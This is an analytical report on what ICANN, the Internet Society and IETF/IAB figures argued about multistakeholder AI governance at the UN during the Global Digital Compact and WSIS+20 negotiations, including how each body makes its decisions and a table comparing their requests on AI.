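# What ICANN, the Internet Society and IETF figures say about multistakeholder AI governance

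## The organisations, how they decide and what "multistakeholder" means

Since 2023, several of the organisations that look after the internet's names and technical standards have argued that governments should not settle the rules for artificial intelligence alone. They say companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups should take part in the decisions directly, as they do for internet names and standards.

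They made the case mainly at the United Nations, first during the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024, and then during WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in December 2025. Most of what they wrote was about the internet or digital policy in general. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of internet engineers, addressed AI most plainly in *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025), a letter of 21 July to the two ambassadors leading the review. An early UN text had proposed leaving AI mostly to governments, and the IAB replied that "a multilateral model alone is not adequate" for a technology moving so fast. ICANN (2025), the body that coordinates domain names, had defended the multistakeholder model to the European Commission two months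 earlier, but it mentioned AI only once, in a list of technologies that depend on a unified internet.

### What each body does

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California non-profit founded in 1998. It looks after the identifiers that must be unique for the internet to remain one network. It coordinates the list of top-level domains (.com, .org and so on), hands out the largest blocks of IP addresses, and keeps the registries of code numbers that internet protocols rely on. It works through contracts, and under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it may not act outside this mission or regulate what people put on websites, and it holds no regulatory authority from any government.

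Five regional internet registries receive address blocks from ICANN and distribute them to network operators in their regions. Operators depend on the registries for addresses that the rest of the internet will recognise. The registries are also private non-profits and grew out of the same engineering community, as the Internet Governance Project (2024), an academic research group, recalled in a keynote on the history of these institutions.

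The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols, the technical rules that let equipment on different networks communicate. It has about 125 working groups and no membership; anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) counted 7,831 participants from 77 countries in 2024. The IAB oversees the standards process, gives long-range technical direction and deals with outside organisations. One of its members has compared it to a foreign office, which explains why it sent the letter to the UN.

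The Internet Society is the IETF's organisational home and the advocate among the three organisations. It makes no rules for anyone, and its influence comes from publishing, lobbying and teaching, including a programme that has trained more than 300 policymakers over a decade.

The UN convenes the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which has led to more than 180 national, regional and youth versions. The Internet Society's *Policy Brief* (2025) acknowledges that the forum has no decision-making power but says it can shape opinion and suggest good practice.

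### How a draft becomes an internet standard

Anyone with an idea for a new protocol may write it up as an Internet-Draft and post it. The draft has no official standing. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a working revision of the IETF's rulebook, states that a draft left unchanged for more than six months counts as expired, and that a draft may become a standard or go no further.

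The formal process begins when a working group, a team with a written charter, adopts the draft. The group then argues over the text on an open mailing list and in meetings that people can join remotely, but it does not vote. At an ICANN meeting in Mumbai in March 2026, the man who wrote the IETF's guidance on consensus explained that an organisation without members cannot say who is entitled to a vote, and that he could bring along his sales staff, his parents and his children to back a protocol (IETF session of ICANN's *How it Works*, 2026). The group's chairs therefore consider the issues people raise, not how many people raise them. The group moves on when participants have dealt with every objection, although this may mean only that most people understood an objection and think the draft already covers it. Option A can stand even if ten thousand people ask for option B, as long as the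 group has answered their arguments. The IETF calls this rough consensus, and the test is whether the participants who still disagree can live with the result.

Once a working group has no open issues left on a draft, its chairs issue a last call within the group, according to the IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*. (AIPREF is writing a way for websites to state whether AI developers may train on their pages, so the IETF already makes standards that touch AI.) The working group then recommends the draft to its area director, one of the managers who together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group. The steering group issues another last call, this time to the whole IETF. According to *How the IETF works*, anyone may comment for at least two weeks, or four if the document did not come from a working group.

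If the steering group approves the text, it is published in the RFC (Request for Comments) series, which contains the internet's standards. A standard starts as a Proposed Standard, which usually requires no working implementation. Promotion to Internet Standard requires substantial real-world use. A participant who thinks a chair misjudged the consensus can appeal to the chair, then the area director, then the steering group and finally the IAB, whose decision on the technical question is final.

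Once the IETF publishes a standard, adoption is voluntary. The IETF has no "protocol police", as its participants like to say. Equipment makers decide whether to implement the standard, network operators decide whether to turn it on, and users decide whether to use it.

The word "multistakeholder" fits the IETF awkwardly, because people take part as individuals and no government, company or charity has a seat. Colleagues from the same firm argue against each other at the microphone. In Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025), Sarah Jennings, who leads on internet standards for the UK government, said this is difficult for officials, who attend as individuals but still have a government's interests to look after. Participants have equal standing, but over half come from industry, according to the IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, at the same session. Ten participants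 drawn by lot select the IETF's leaders, and a cap limits how many of the ten may come from one company. This stops a large employer from filling the leadership with its own people, but it cannot do much about who gets paid to spend their working week on standards.

### How ICANN makes a rule that binds

ICANN's procedure has votes, seats and thresholds, and some companies have to obey the result. For example, the Generic Names Supporting Organization handles rules about generic top-level domains (those, such as .com, that belong to no country). It includes registries, registrars, other businesses and non-commercial groups.

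ICANN staff first write an issue report, which includes the general counsel's opinion on whether the matter falls within ICANN's mission. The public then comments on the report, and the organisation's council decides whether to go ahead. If it does, a working group publishes an initial report, takes another round of comments and sends a final report to the council. The council votes, and whatever it approves goes to ICANN's Board.

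The Board must adopt a policy that a supermajority of the council supports unless more than two thirds of the Board find that the policy is against the interests of ICANN or its community. If council support was weaker, a simple majority of the Board can reject the policy on the same grounds. When the Board rejects a policy, it must give written reasons. The council may then amend or reaffirm its recommendation, and the Board votes again under the same thresholds.

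Governments take part through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which advises the Board. "The GAC is not involved in policy development," Carlos Reyes of ICANN's staff told newcomers in the policy session of ICANN's *How It Works* (2026). If the governments agree on advice and none formally objects, the Board needs a vote of at least 60% to reject it, and must then try in good faith to find a solution both sides can accept. A single government can therefore remove that protection by formally objecting.

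Contracts make the finished policy binding. ICANN defines a registry as the organisation that maintains the master database of names under a domain such as .com; registrars sell those names to the public. Both sign agreements with ICANN that oblige them to follow the rules listed in its *Consensus Policies*. This comes close to regulation of one small industry, and it works because almost no one can reach a domain outside ICANN's root.

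The same list gives some idea of how fast ICANN decides. In May 2018 the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, came into conflict with the old practice of publishing domain name registrants' details. Within days of the deadline, the Board adopted emergency rules valid for a year, and in May 2019 it adopted the community's permanent replacement. That policy took effect on 21 August 2025, with an interim version in force for the six years between. When a participant in Mumbai asked whether ICANN could keep up with technologies such as AI, Reyes answered that many institutions are deliberate by design and do not respond at once. That is a reasonable defence of ICANN, but it is harder to reconcile with the IAB's assertion that multistakeholder models have "proven effective in managing rapidly evolving technologies". The IAB probably had the IETF more in mind.

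The IGF needs no comparable procedure because it has nothing to enact. Participants discuss issues and may change their minds. AI is already on its agenda. In its *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence input to the 20-year review* (2025), the network describes itself as "an active multistakeholder mechanism on AI governance". In its letter, the IAB asked for a broader range of participants in any AI governance framework and presented the IGF's approach as suited to the internet, data and AI together. This request is more modest than it first sounds, because the IAB did not propose that anyone draft rules for AI the way the IETF drafts protocols.

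### Multistakeholder and multilateral

Multistakeholder governance is decision-making or deliberation in which governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics all take part directly. The term therefore covers both a Board vote that binds the operator of .com and a panel discussion. Multilateral governance is decision-making by governments, usually through a treaty body or the UN, with others consulted at most.

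The Internet Governance Project's keynote criticised the term "multistakeholder" for this looseness. The speaker argued that any organisation can call itself multistakeholder by inviting a lot of people, and that the label obscures the real question, "who decides?" The speaker said the word came from UN summits of the 1990s and that internet people adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when governments at the World Summit were challenging ICANN's legitimacy. By this account, ICANN's founders had talked about privatisation, and their innovation was to give authority to non-state actors and leave governments advising a private corporation. ICANN's bylaws support this to a fair extent, since they call for policy-making "led by the private sector", although they count civil society, academics and end users as part of that sector.

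The Internet Society, in its brief updated on 26 November 2025, defends the model on more practical grounds. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks in many jurisdictions, and a law or treaty does not reconfigure them. Their operators have to carry out decisions, and the society argues that they are more likely to accept a decision, and will work harder to make it succeed, if they helped to shape it. It also holds that consensus forces people to explain themselves and compromise, whereas a majority vote often leaves out the minority's interests.

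No single group has all the relevant expertise. At the June 2025 session, Danyliw gave the example of engineers and policymakers working on the detection of unwanted location trackers. They thought they understood the threat until specialists in intimate partner violence showed them that their starting point was wrong.

The point about implementation seems the strongest of these, because it identifies a mechanism that can be seen in the IETF's voluntary standards. The society's wider claim, that the model is more inclusive than others, is less well supported. The brief doesn't compare the model with any actual treaty body, and the difficulties it lists count against the claim. Following so many forums takes time and money, which is hard on unpaid volunteers and smaller developing countries. A few very large technology companies have made it harder to keep business interests from dominating.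 The society also complains that AI now draws attention away from older problems, such as connecting remote areas.

These bodies describe the alternative they worry about as "multilateral" or "centralized" governance. ICANN warned the European Commission against "a multilateral top-down approach" that could exclude stakeholders and fragment the network, and the IAB objected to the word "multilateral" where it wanted "multistakeholder". "Multilateral capture" is an outsider's summary of these concerns. The bodies do use the word "capture", but in a broader or different sense. Under its bylaws, ICANN should balance the interests of all stakeholders "while also avoiding capture", and IETF participants use the word for a takeover of the leadership.

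### In whose name

The statements also differ in whose position they represent. The IAB's letter, signed by its chair, Tommy Pauly, and ICANN's *Follow-up WSIS+20 Informal Stakeholder Consultation Session on 29 July 2025* (2025), which ICANN delivered at the UN in New York, are formal submissions that give each organisation's position. But the IAB's letter represents only the IAB's position. It did not go through the working groups and last calls that a standard does, and the thousands of people who take part in the IETF have not agreed to it.

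A speech or blog post by someone in office carries less weight than a formal statement by the organisation. In the IETF's *Experiences from IGF 2025* (2025), the IAB member Dhruv Dhody describes speaking for the technical community at the forum's closing ceremony. He mentions AI governance among the panels that colleagues joined, but takes no position on it. Engineers who hold or once held posts in these bodies also sign open letters in a personal capacity. A signature is evidence of the signer's own view and does not commit the organisation, even when the signer's title appears beside the name.

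## 2023 and 2024: the dispute over the Global Digital Compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Global Digital Compact in 2021, and in May 2023 he published a policy brief on what it might contain. He suggested a new annual meeting, the Digital Cooperation Forum, to follow up on the agreement, while the IGF would continue to handle internet issues. On 19 June his envoy on technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke online to a European internet governance conference in Tampere, Finland. Participants already worried that the new forum would duplicate the IGF, according to EuroDIG's session report, *Let’s promote the European vision for digital governance and cooperation* (2023).

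Gill told them that preparation for the forum would be "tripartite", involving governments, the private sector and civil society, and he counted engineers and academics as civil society. He added that people now clearly understood the value of independent scientific expertise, "particularly around AI".

### Where engineers belong

Two months later, on 21 August, Sally Costerton, Paul Wilson and John Curran objected in *The Global Digital Compact* to what they called a top-down attempt to minimise the technical community's role. Costerton was ICANN's interim chief executive, and Wilson and Curran ran APNIC and ARIN, the regional registries for the Asia-Pacific and North America. They feared that a three-party model would erase the distinct role of the people who keep the network's standards, addresses and core infrastructure working, and wrote that the technical community had never been part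 of civil society.

They also pointed out that the internet had grown from one billion users in 2005 to more than five billion, and credited the multistakeholder model with part of that success. The growth is weak evidence for the model, since cheap phones and private investment in networks would explain much of it under almost any form of governance. They did not comment on AI themselves, and their post mentions it only in a quotation from Gill.

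The Internet Governance Project, which generally supports ICANN and the registries, thought the three had started a pointless dispute. It argued that the UN can sort people into whatever categories it likes in its own non-binding forums, but has no authority over internet standards, names or addresses. The IETF, ICANN and the registries hold some of that authority, and national regulators hold the rest. Governments tried and failed to change this at the World Summit, and in the Project's view the United States settled the matter in October 2016, when it gave up its oversight of ICANN's core registries. The Project considered national governments the real danger. Among its examples were a British proposal against end-to-end encryption and American talk of blocking Chinese apps.

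Both sides appealed to the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Paragraph 34 defines internet governance as the work of "governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". Paragraph 35 assigns roles to these three groups and to intergovernmental and international organisations. In paragraph 36, governments acknowledged the contribution of the academic and technical communities "within those stakeholder groups mentioned in paragraph 35".

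The word "within" in paragraph 36 favours the Internet Governance Project's reading. Costerton and colleagues take the paragraph to mean that engineers contribute to the work of each group, which comes close to conceding the point. Gill's version also differs slightly from the text. He put all engineers in civil society, whereas paragraph 36 spreads them across the groups, so that one employed by a network operator could count as private sector. The Project's account is slightly incomplete too, because it quoted the entries for states, business and civil society, added "That's it", and left out the two entries that follow.

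The three executives' post also cited better evidence: in the outcome of the summit's ten-year review, governments listed the technical and academic communities separately from civil society. The Project did not answer this point. The UN had therefore come to name engineers separately, as the executives said, but it had not done so in Tunis.

The Tunis Agenda is awkward for them in other ways. It describes policy authority over public issues as "the sovereign right of States", says that international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and calls for a multistakeholder approach only "as far as possible". The Internet Governance Project argued that governments used the language of separate roles to keep public policy for themselves, and that nobody corrected this until the NETmundial meeting in Brazil. On that reading, which the wording supports,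 the Agenda gives engineers a good claim to run technical functions but a poor claim to share in policy, which is most of what governments want to settle about AI.

### The open letter of July 2024

Some internet figures wanted a wider remit for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, chaired its Leadership Panel, a group of prominent people who promote the forum. Cerf (2024) said in a statement for a UN consultation on 1 March 2024 that the IGF had grown into "a Global Digital Forum" and offered it as a way to track the Compact. After the Compact's first draft appeared, he and Carol Roach, who chaired the committee that plans the IGF's programme, wrote a letter for the IGF to the negotiators. They welcomed the draft as a solid basis for discussion but objected that it treated internet governance separately from the governance of technologies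 that use the internet. They also objected to new bodies under the UN. They did not name AI, but their argument would cover much of it.

By June the negotiation had turned against them. Lynch (2024) reported in *Who will control the internet?* that China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had proposed amendments that would give governments a "leading role" in decisions about the internet. The 27 June draft endorsed both multilateral and multistakeholder approaches.

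On 1 July, nearly forty engineers published *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024), addressed to Guterres and Gill. Cerf signed it, as did Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and two former IETF chairs, Brian Carpenter and Lars Eggert.

The signatories wrote that open groups working by consensus had built and maintained the internet and the web, mainly in the IETF and in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's standards. They measured the success of this work by the communication, education and commerce it made possible. The internet has no centre of control because it consists of separate networks that each take part for their own reasons, and the signatories regarded this as an essential property. They argued that a "hierarchical model of governance over technical matters" would erode this architecture. Some proposals for the Compact, they wrote,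 "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", which they said would harm the internet and the world's economies and societies.

They also complained that governments were negotiating the Compact among themselves and that standards bodies had only weak ways to take part. They asked the UN to keep proposals for digital governance consistent with the practice that had produced the internet.

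The signatories accepted that states have a duty to protect their citizens, that technical design cannot by itself deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that government engagement "is needed to deal with many abuses". But they objected to rules that reach into the internet's infrastructure. Cerf made the same distinction to Ermert in *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization of network governance*. He worried that governments with an understandable wish to curb abuse would choose remedies that damage the underlying network.

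The signatories' inference from a distributed network to distributed governance seems weaker than they suggested. The internet already depends on some central coordination, such as ICANN's single list of top-level domains, and a central rule about fraud or privacy need not change how networks connect. The argument is strongest against proposals to put routing, addressing or protocols under a hierarchy, but the signatories did not identify which passages of the draft would do that.

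They also asked for more than their reasons support. Their reasons concern the internet and the web, but the request covers "digital governance", which includes AI. The letter never mentions AI, and nothing in the account of independent networks shows that AI lacks a centre of control or should lack one.

Some signatories, speaking for themselves, did make the connection when reporters asked. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Lynch that centralising complex systems, including the internet and AI, was "a recipe for disaster". Cerf's point was narrower. He asked Ermert whether the Secretary-General would again hand-pick the members of new global committees on AI, which is a question about appointments and is compatible with having such committees.

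According to a note above the names, everyone signed "in a personal capacity" and affiliations were for information only. Some signatories held office at the time, including David Schinazi of the IAB and Colin Perkins, who chaired the IETF's sister body for research. Some readers still took the letter for a statement by the organisations. Storyboard18's *Tech leaders write open letter to UN over global digital compact* (2024) listed the IETF, the W3C and the Internet Society's Board of Trustees as "technical bodies involved", and someone forwarded the text to an ICANN mailing list with the subject line "Open Letter from IETF".

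### Who else objected, and to what

The UN's plans for AI were in trouble for other reasons. In early July, a draft from Guterres's advisory body on AI leaked. It described "a global governance deficit with respect to AI" and proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and an AI office in the UN secretariat. The advisers had first wanted $1 billion to start the fund but later cut this to $100 million. According to Lynch, governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in principle but resisted a central role for the Secretary-General. The next draft of the Compact dropped the fund and postponed the office. The United States circulated a confidential paper calling any new mechanism premature.

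That draft, Revision 3, went to all 193 member states on 12 July under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes if nobody objects by a deadline. More than ten states and blocs objected, including the EU, the United States, Russia and the Group of 77, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) from DENIC, the German domain registry. Western governments disliked the new institutions in the chapters on AI, data and follow-up, and wanted more support for the IGF. Opposition to new UN institutions therefore came from several powerful governments with votes as well as from engineers whom governments had shut out.

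On 7 August, nineteen organisations that run or sell domain names or distribute IP addresses issued a joint statement as the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism. Nominet's *Growing technical coalition raises concerns about UN Global Digital Compact process* (2024) explains that the coalition began with the British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand domain registries. This time the organisations themselves signed, including APNIC and the operator of .org, but not ICANN or ARIN. They complained that they could not tell what had happened to their earlier comments and that Revision 3 had not been published. They wanted fewer UN-led initiatives and a stronger IGF, but did not discuss AI. They defined multistakeholder governance as decisions about the internet's operation in which all groups take part "on equal footing", which goes well beyond the separate roles set out at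 Tunis.

The Global Digital Justice Forum replied the same month. The Forum, a group of civil society organisations that work on digital rights, many of them in developing countries, called the engineers' fear of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist". It argued that governments already had to work with business, civil society and the technical community under the current draft, and that states have a duty to secure people's access to the digital economy, which the market had failed to deliver. The Forum also described the "bottom-up, collaborative and inclusive" model praised in the open letter as an aspiration, and said that in practice the status quo had let large technology companies capture markets and the digital commons. It wanted governments to move towards "accountable global data and AI governance architectures".

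The Forum's claim that half the world was still offline is wrong, or at least dated. In March, Cerf had put the number offline at about 2.5 billion people, less than a third of the world's population. The market's failure is therefore smaller than the Forum claimed, though still very large.

The two sides were also partly discussing different texts. The engineers' letter of 1 July objected to the draft of 27 June. The Forum cited Revision 3, in which the negotiators had removed the reference to "multilateral" approaches and listed the technical community among those who should be fully involved. The Forum's first point is therefore a fair description of the situation in August but a less fair reply to the engineers' letter.

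The complaint about large companies is harder to dismiss. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian organisation in the Forum, told Bot Populi that "laissez-faire multistakeholderism" had let those companies capture the places where rules are made. The engineers had credited their model with serving the world for half a century. They could answer that the IETF does not regulate social media or online markets and never claimed to, but if the model gets credit for the commerce that grew on the network, it is reasonable to ask whether it also bears some responsibility for the concentration of that commerce in large companies. Critics can cite that concentration as a reason not to use the model for AI.

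### Whether Cerf changed his mind

On 19 August Cerf and Roach wrote to the negotiators again. The Bot Populi article described Cerf as "backtracking from his earlier stance" by endorsing Revision 3 a few days after the Forum's rejoinder.

The letter from the Internet Governance Forum (2024) was warmer than the one he had signed in July. He and Roach found "much to support" and praised the paragraph that listed every stakeholder group and called the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for internet governance. They did not repeat the charge of centralisation. However, they objected to four paragraphs on follow-up, one of which scheduled a high-level review of the Compact at the General Assembly. They thought these paragraphs could create a parallel set of UN processes cut off from the World Summit's, and they asked for further negotiation.

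The August letter returns to the position Cerf and Roach took in the spring, when they welcomed the text but opposed new UN bodies. That earlier letter is the best evidence that "backtracking" is a poor description of what Cerf did. The draft had also changed in the direction the open letter had asked for, and Cerf signed in July for himself but in August on behalf of the IGF, which had an interest in being given a role. Speaking to the negotiators on 22 August, Cerf (2024) again offered the IGF's help in tracking the Compact's implementation.

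### What governments adopted

The UN General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to *The Pact for the Future*. The Compact is not legally binding.

The technical community got much of what it wanted on internet governance. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* keeps internet governance multistakeholder and the IGF as the main place to discuss it. CENTR, the association of European domain registries, noted in *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024) that multistakeholder cooperation was one of thirteen guiding principles, that the technical community was among the key stakeholders, and that governments had promised to address the risk of the internet fragmenting. The text does not include equal footing and keeps the old formula of "respective roles and responsibilities". Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society, who pointed out the formula, also remarked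 in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact* on the "limited input" of everyone except governments.

In the Compact's chapter on AI, reproduced by the UN's telecommunications agency in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, governments committed themselves to promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, and to helping developing countries build, use and govern them. They also agreed to create two bodies "within the United Nations". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from different fields and a balance of regions, is to assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with other stakeholders. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global*, and IISD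 reported that the first dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue writes rules, so the Compact did not hand control of AI to governments in the way the open letter's signatories had feared for the internet. The panel gathers evidence and the dialogue is open to outsiders, which makes them closer to the IGF than to a treaty regulator. But both are within the UN, like the proposals that engineers had resisted. In *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, collected by Hendrix (2024), Komaitis complained that nobody knew what the new bodies would do, only that "they will live within the UN". He expected this to put pressure on multistakeholder practice. In the same collection, Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament, welcomed the panel as a possible source of common facts, on the model of the UN's climate panel.

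CENTR thought it "not entirely surprising" that governments had negotiated only among themselves when the subjects included something as politicised as AI. Outside groups could make short oral statements at consultations, but there was no discussion afterwards and no notes were published. CENTR advised pressing for a more open process in the following year's WSIS+20 review, where the IAB would address AI explicitly.

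## 2025 and 2026: what they asked for on AI at the UN, and what was adopted

The two ambassadors who led the WSIS+20 review, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, circulated an outline for comment before drafting a text for governments to negotiate. The outline, the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Elements Paper* (2025), was dated 20 June and dealt with AI in paragraphs 70 to 76. Over the following six months, the IAB, the Internet Society and ICANN commented on successive drafts. They agreed about the internet but asked for different things on AI, on which ICANN asked for almost nothing.

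### The IAB's letter of 21 July

The IAB welcomed the paper's attention to managing AI's risks and to keeping AI from widening the digital divide. It objected to paragraphs 73 to 76, which it described as "a predominantly multilateral approach to AI governance". It also complained that the paper acknowledged no role for civil society, academia or the technical community in governing AI.

The description fits the first two of those paragraphs. Paragraph 73 referred to a "global governance deficit with regard to AI", much as Guterres's advisers had a year earlier, and gave the UN, as "the most inclusive multilateral platform", an essential role in dealing with it. Paragraph 74 began "We will govern AI in the public interest", and in a General Assembly resolution "we" means the member states.

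The description fits the other two less well. Paragraph 75 took note of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that governments had promised in the Compact, and it described the Dialogue as "involving governments and other stakeholders". Paragraph 76 only announced that proposals would follow in the next draft. The IAB was right that the drafters had not named any of the three groups, but the drafters had not entirely excluded participants from outside government.

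The IAB argued that a multilateral model "alone is not adequate" because new uses of AI appear faster than anyone can fully assess their implications. It said multistakeholder models had managed fast-changing technologies on the internet "inclusively and adaptively", and concluded that "any proposed AI governance framework" should include a broader range of groups. The IAB gave no example of an open body making a decision about the internet faster or better than governments would have, so its argument about AI rests on the internet's general success.

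The word "alone" still allows governments a role, possibly the main one. The IAB did not say whether the other groups should vote or only advise. Earlier in the letter, it called participation "on an equal footing" the bedrock of internet governance, but it did not ask for equal footing on AI.

It made a similar objection to paragraph 59, which called for internet governance to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". Fiona Alexander of American University had noticed the same sentence a month earlier in an exchange on an ICANN mailing list (Alexander, Cancio and Drake, *Thoughts on WSIS+20 elements paper*, 2025). She identified it as wording from 2003 without the qualifications that governments had agreed at the time. That makes it look more like careless reuse of an old text than a new plan to put governments in charge, though old wording can still do damage if governments adopt it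 again.

The IAB ended its remarks on AI by discussing the IGF. It approved of treating the internet, data and AI as distinct areas, but argued that they overlap strongly and need coordinated development. It added that the IGF was already dealing with all three. The IGF's Policy Network on AI is some evidence for this.

Supporters of the forum disagreed in June about how much of AI it can cover. On the same mailing list, Jorge Cancio of the Swiss communications office proposed renaming it the Digital Governance Forum or Digital Cooperation Forum, because the public takes "internet governance" to mean something narrow and does not realise that the IGF discusses AI. William Drake, a long-standing participant in these debates, preferred to keep the name and the focus on the internet. He thought that many AI issues, though not all, fit the existing definition of internet governance, and gave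 the use of AI in molecular research as an example of one that does not. On that view, the IGF is a more natural place to discuss AI that people use online than laboratory uses that may carry serious risks.

### A narrower request in the second letter

The ambassadors' next text, the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), dropped the passages that had bothered the IAB most: those on the governance deficit and the UN's essential role, and the statement "We will govern AI". In the draft, governments would instead "reaffirm the approach" to AI that they had adopted in the Compact. They would also ask the Secretary-General for a research programme and a fellowship to train government officials, and welcome a Global Dialogue involving "Governments and all relevant stakeholders".

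In its letter on this draft, the IAB said it appreciated that the drafters had taken up several of its suggestions, and highlighted their recognition of the technical and academic communities. It is hard to tell how much the IAB influenced the AI passage. Governments had been negotiating the panel and the Dialogue separately, and one of the new paragraphs repeats wording from their resolution almost exactly. The drafters may simply have preferred to refer to what governments had already agreed.

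The IAB now asked for less. It recommended that the outcome recognise the IGF's role in "facilitating multistakeholder dialogue on emerging technologies, including AI", arguing that separate discussions would overlook how AI systems and the internet depend on each other. It did not repeat the claim that governments alone are inadequate for AI or object to any of the six AI paragraphs. It still gave a general warning against a "multilateral framing", but tied that warning to the governance model behind the internet's growth.

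The IAB had gone from asking for wider participation in any AI framework to asking for a mention of an existing discussion forum. This may have been tactical, since the most objectionable wording had been removed and a permanent IGF was achievable. The new request was also closer to the IAB's own field, because internet engineers can claim to know about the link between AI and the internet.

### What the Internet Society proposed

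The Internet Society at first argued that the existing UN framework was enough. In its *Remarks Provided During the Follow-up WSIS+20 Informal Stakeholder Consultation Session* (2025), on 29 July, it told the ambassadors that smartphones, cloud computing "and even AI" build on the framework that the World Summit had created. It therefore saw no need for new "action lines", the headings under which the UN organises its work on digital development. The society probably meant that the existing action lines are broad enough to include AI. That is more plausible than the literal claim, which is doubtful because it is hard to see how a list of development goals contributed to building the technology.

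The Internet Society's detailed comments came on 3 October in its *WSIS+20 Zero Draft Matrix* (2025), where staff and community members marked paragraphs as positive, in need of improvement or concerning. They commented on two of the six paragraphs about AI. They marked paragraph 97, on AI's growing impact and possible harms, as positive and advised "Retain language".

The Internet Society wanted the drafters to improve paragraph 98, which reaffirmed the Compact's approach, by aligning it with the Compact's own sentence on a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach". That sentence calls for the full and equal representation of all countries and "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders". The society said that wording better reflected the multistakeholder nature of AI governance.

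This was a cautious proposal, since governments had accepted the sentence a year earlier and paragraph 98 already reaffirmed it indirectly. The society also read rather a lot into the sentence. "Meaningful participation" could mean either a share in decisions or a well-run consultation, and the first half of the sentence is about how countries are represented. The society did not comment on the paragraphs about the fellowship, the panel or the Dialogue.

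By November the Internet Society had dropped AI as a separate topic. Its *WSIS+20 Revision 1 (Rev. 1) Matrix* (2025), dated 18 November, covers only the society's priorities for the revised draft and has no section on AI. The matrix does propose single-word edits on other subjects, such as "global digital governance" in place of "international", because "international" traditionally refers to cooperation among governments. Its only edit to a phrase about AI is in a list of digital public goods, where it changes "open artificial intelligence models" to "open artificial intelligence and data models".

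Sally Wentworth, the society's chief executive, returned to AI three weeks later, on 9 December, as governments gathered in New York for the last negotiations. In *Why the UN's Next Decision on Internet Governance Matters for Everyone* (Wentworth, 2025), she called AI a stark reminder of how fast technology can shift. "But without the Internet, there is no AI," she wrote, adding that how people look after the network shapes how everything built on it turns out. She credited the multistakeholder model with helping the internet through earlier changes, because people who understand the stakes first-hand help to steer it.

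She asked governments to reaffirm the multistakeholder model and make the IGF permanent, but made no specific request on AI. AI does depend on the internet, as she describes, since people reach most AI systems over it. That is a good reason to keep the network working, but it does little to settle who should set rules for AI models. Her post has a disclaimer that its views may or may not reflect the society's official positions.

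### How far ICANN went

ICANN said more about the structure of the review than about AI. ICANN's submission on the Elements Paper (2025), dated 24 July, complained that the paper split digital governance into separate issues, which could lead to duplicate forums when the IGF already had a broad enough mandate. This put ICANN somewhat at odds with the IAB, which had welcomed the separation of internet, data and AI three days earlier.

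Its one suggestion on AI governance followed from that complaint. It wrote that the IGF "could be repackaged or regrouped" to show how AI governance connects with data policy and the internet's infrastructure, and that future programmes could give more attention to coordination among them. ICANN came closest to the IAB's general claim when it wrote that the multistakeholder model of internet governance should continue to help with "new and emerging areas". It did not name AI there, and it did not comment on the AI paragraphs the IAB had objected to.

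In its input on the Zero Draft of 3 October 2025, ICANN called the text well crafted and again did not comment on the AI paragraphs. It asked the drafters to list the technical community separately from academia, to encourage wider use of domain names in local languages, and to keep the decision to make the IGF permanent. It attached a working paper by its staff, *The IGF We Want*, which proposes that the forum's themes "should be relevant to the Internet and the Internet ecosystem". That would allow plenty of discussion of AI, but the paper does not propose making the IGF a forum on AI in general.

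Kurtis Lindqvist, ICANN's chief executive, made a similar case in a speech on the World Summit process. According to a summary by Armenia's Internet Society NGO, he called cooperation, trust and broad participation the only way to govern technical systems effectively. He listed the rapid advance of AI and the abuse of domain names among the challenges ahead, and described ICANN's role as non-political and focused on keeping the internet unified and interoperable.

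ICANN defended its own remit, the IGF and the multistakeholder model for the internet. It made no proposal for governing AI, which is unsurprising because its bylaws confine it to names, numbers and protocol registries.

| Body | Document | Request on AI | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAB | Letter on the Elements Paper, 21 July 2025 | Include more groups in any framework for governing AI | Directly, with the claim that a multilateral model alone is inadequate |
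| IAB | Letter on the Zero Draft | Recognise the IGF as a place for dialogue on AI | As a formal recommendation, but only about discussion |
| Internet Society | Zero Draft matrix, 3 October 2025 | Use the Compact's sentence on the participation of all stakeholders | Mildly, in words governments had already accepted |
| Internet Society | Comments on the first revision, 18 November 2025 | Nothing on AI governance | Not applicable |
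| ICANN | Elements Paper submission, 24 July 2025 | Arrange the IGF's work to show how AI governance, data policy and infrastructure intersect | Tentatively ("could") |
| ICANN | Zero Draft input, 3 October 2025 | Nothing | Not applicable |

### The December outcome

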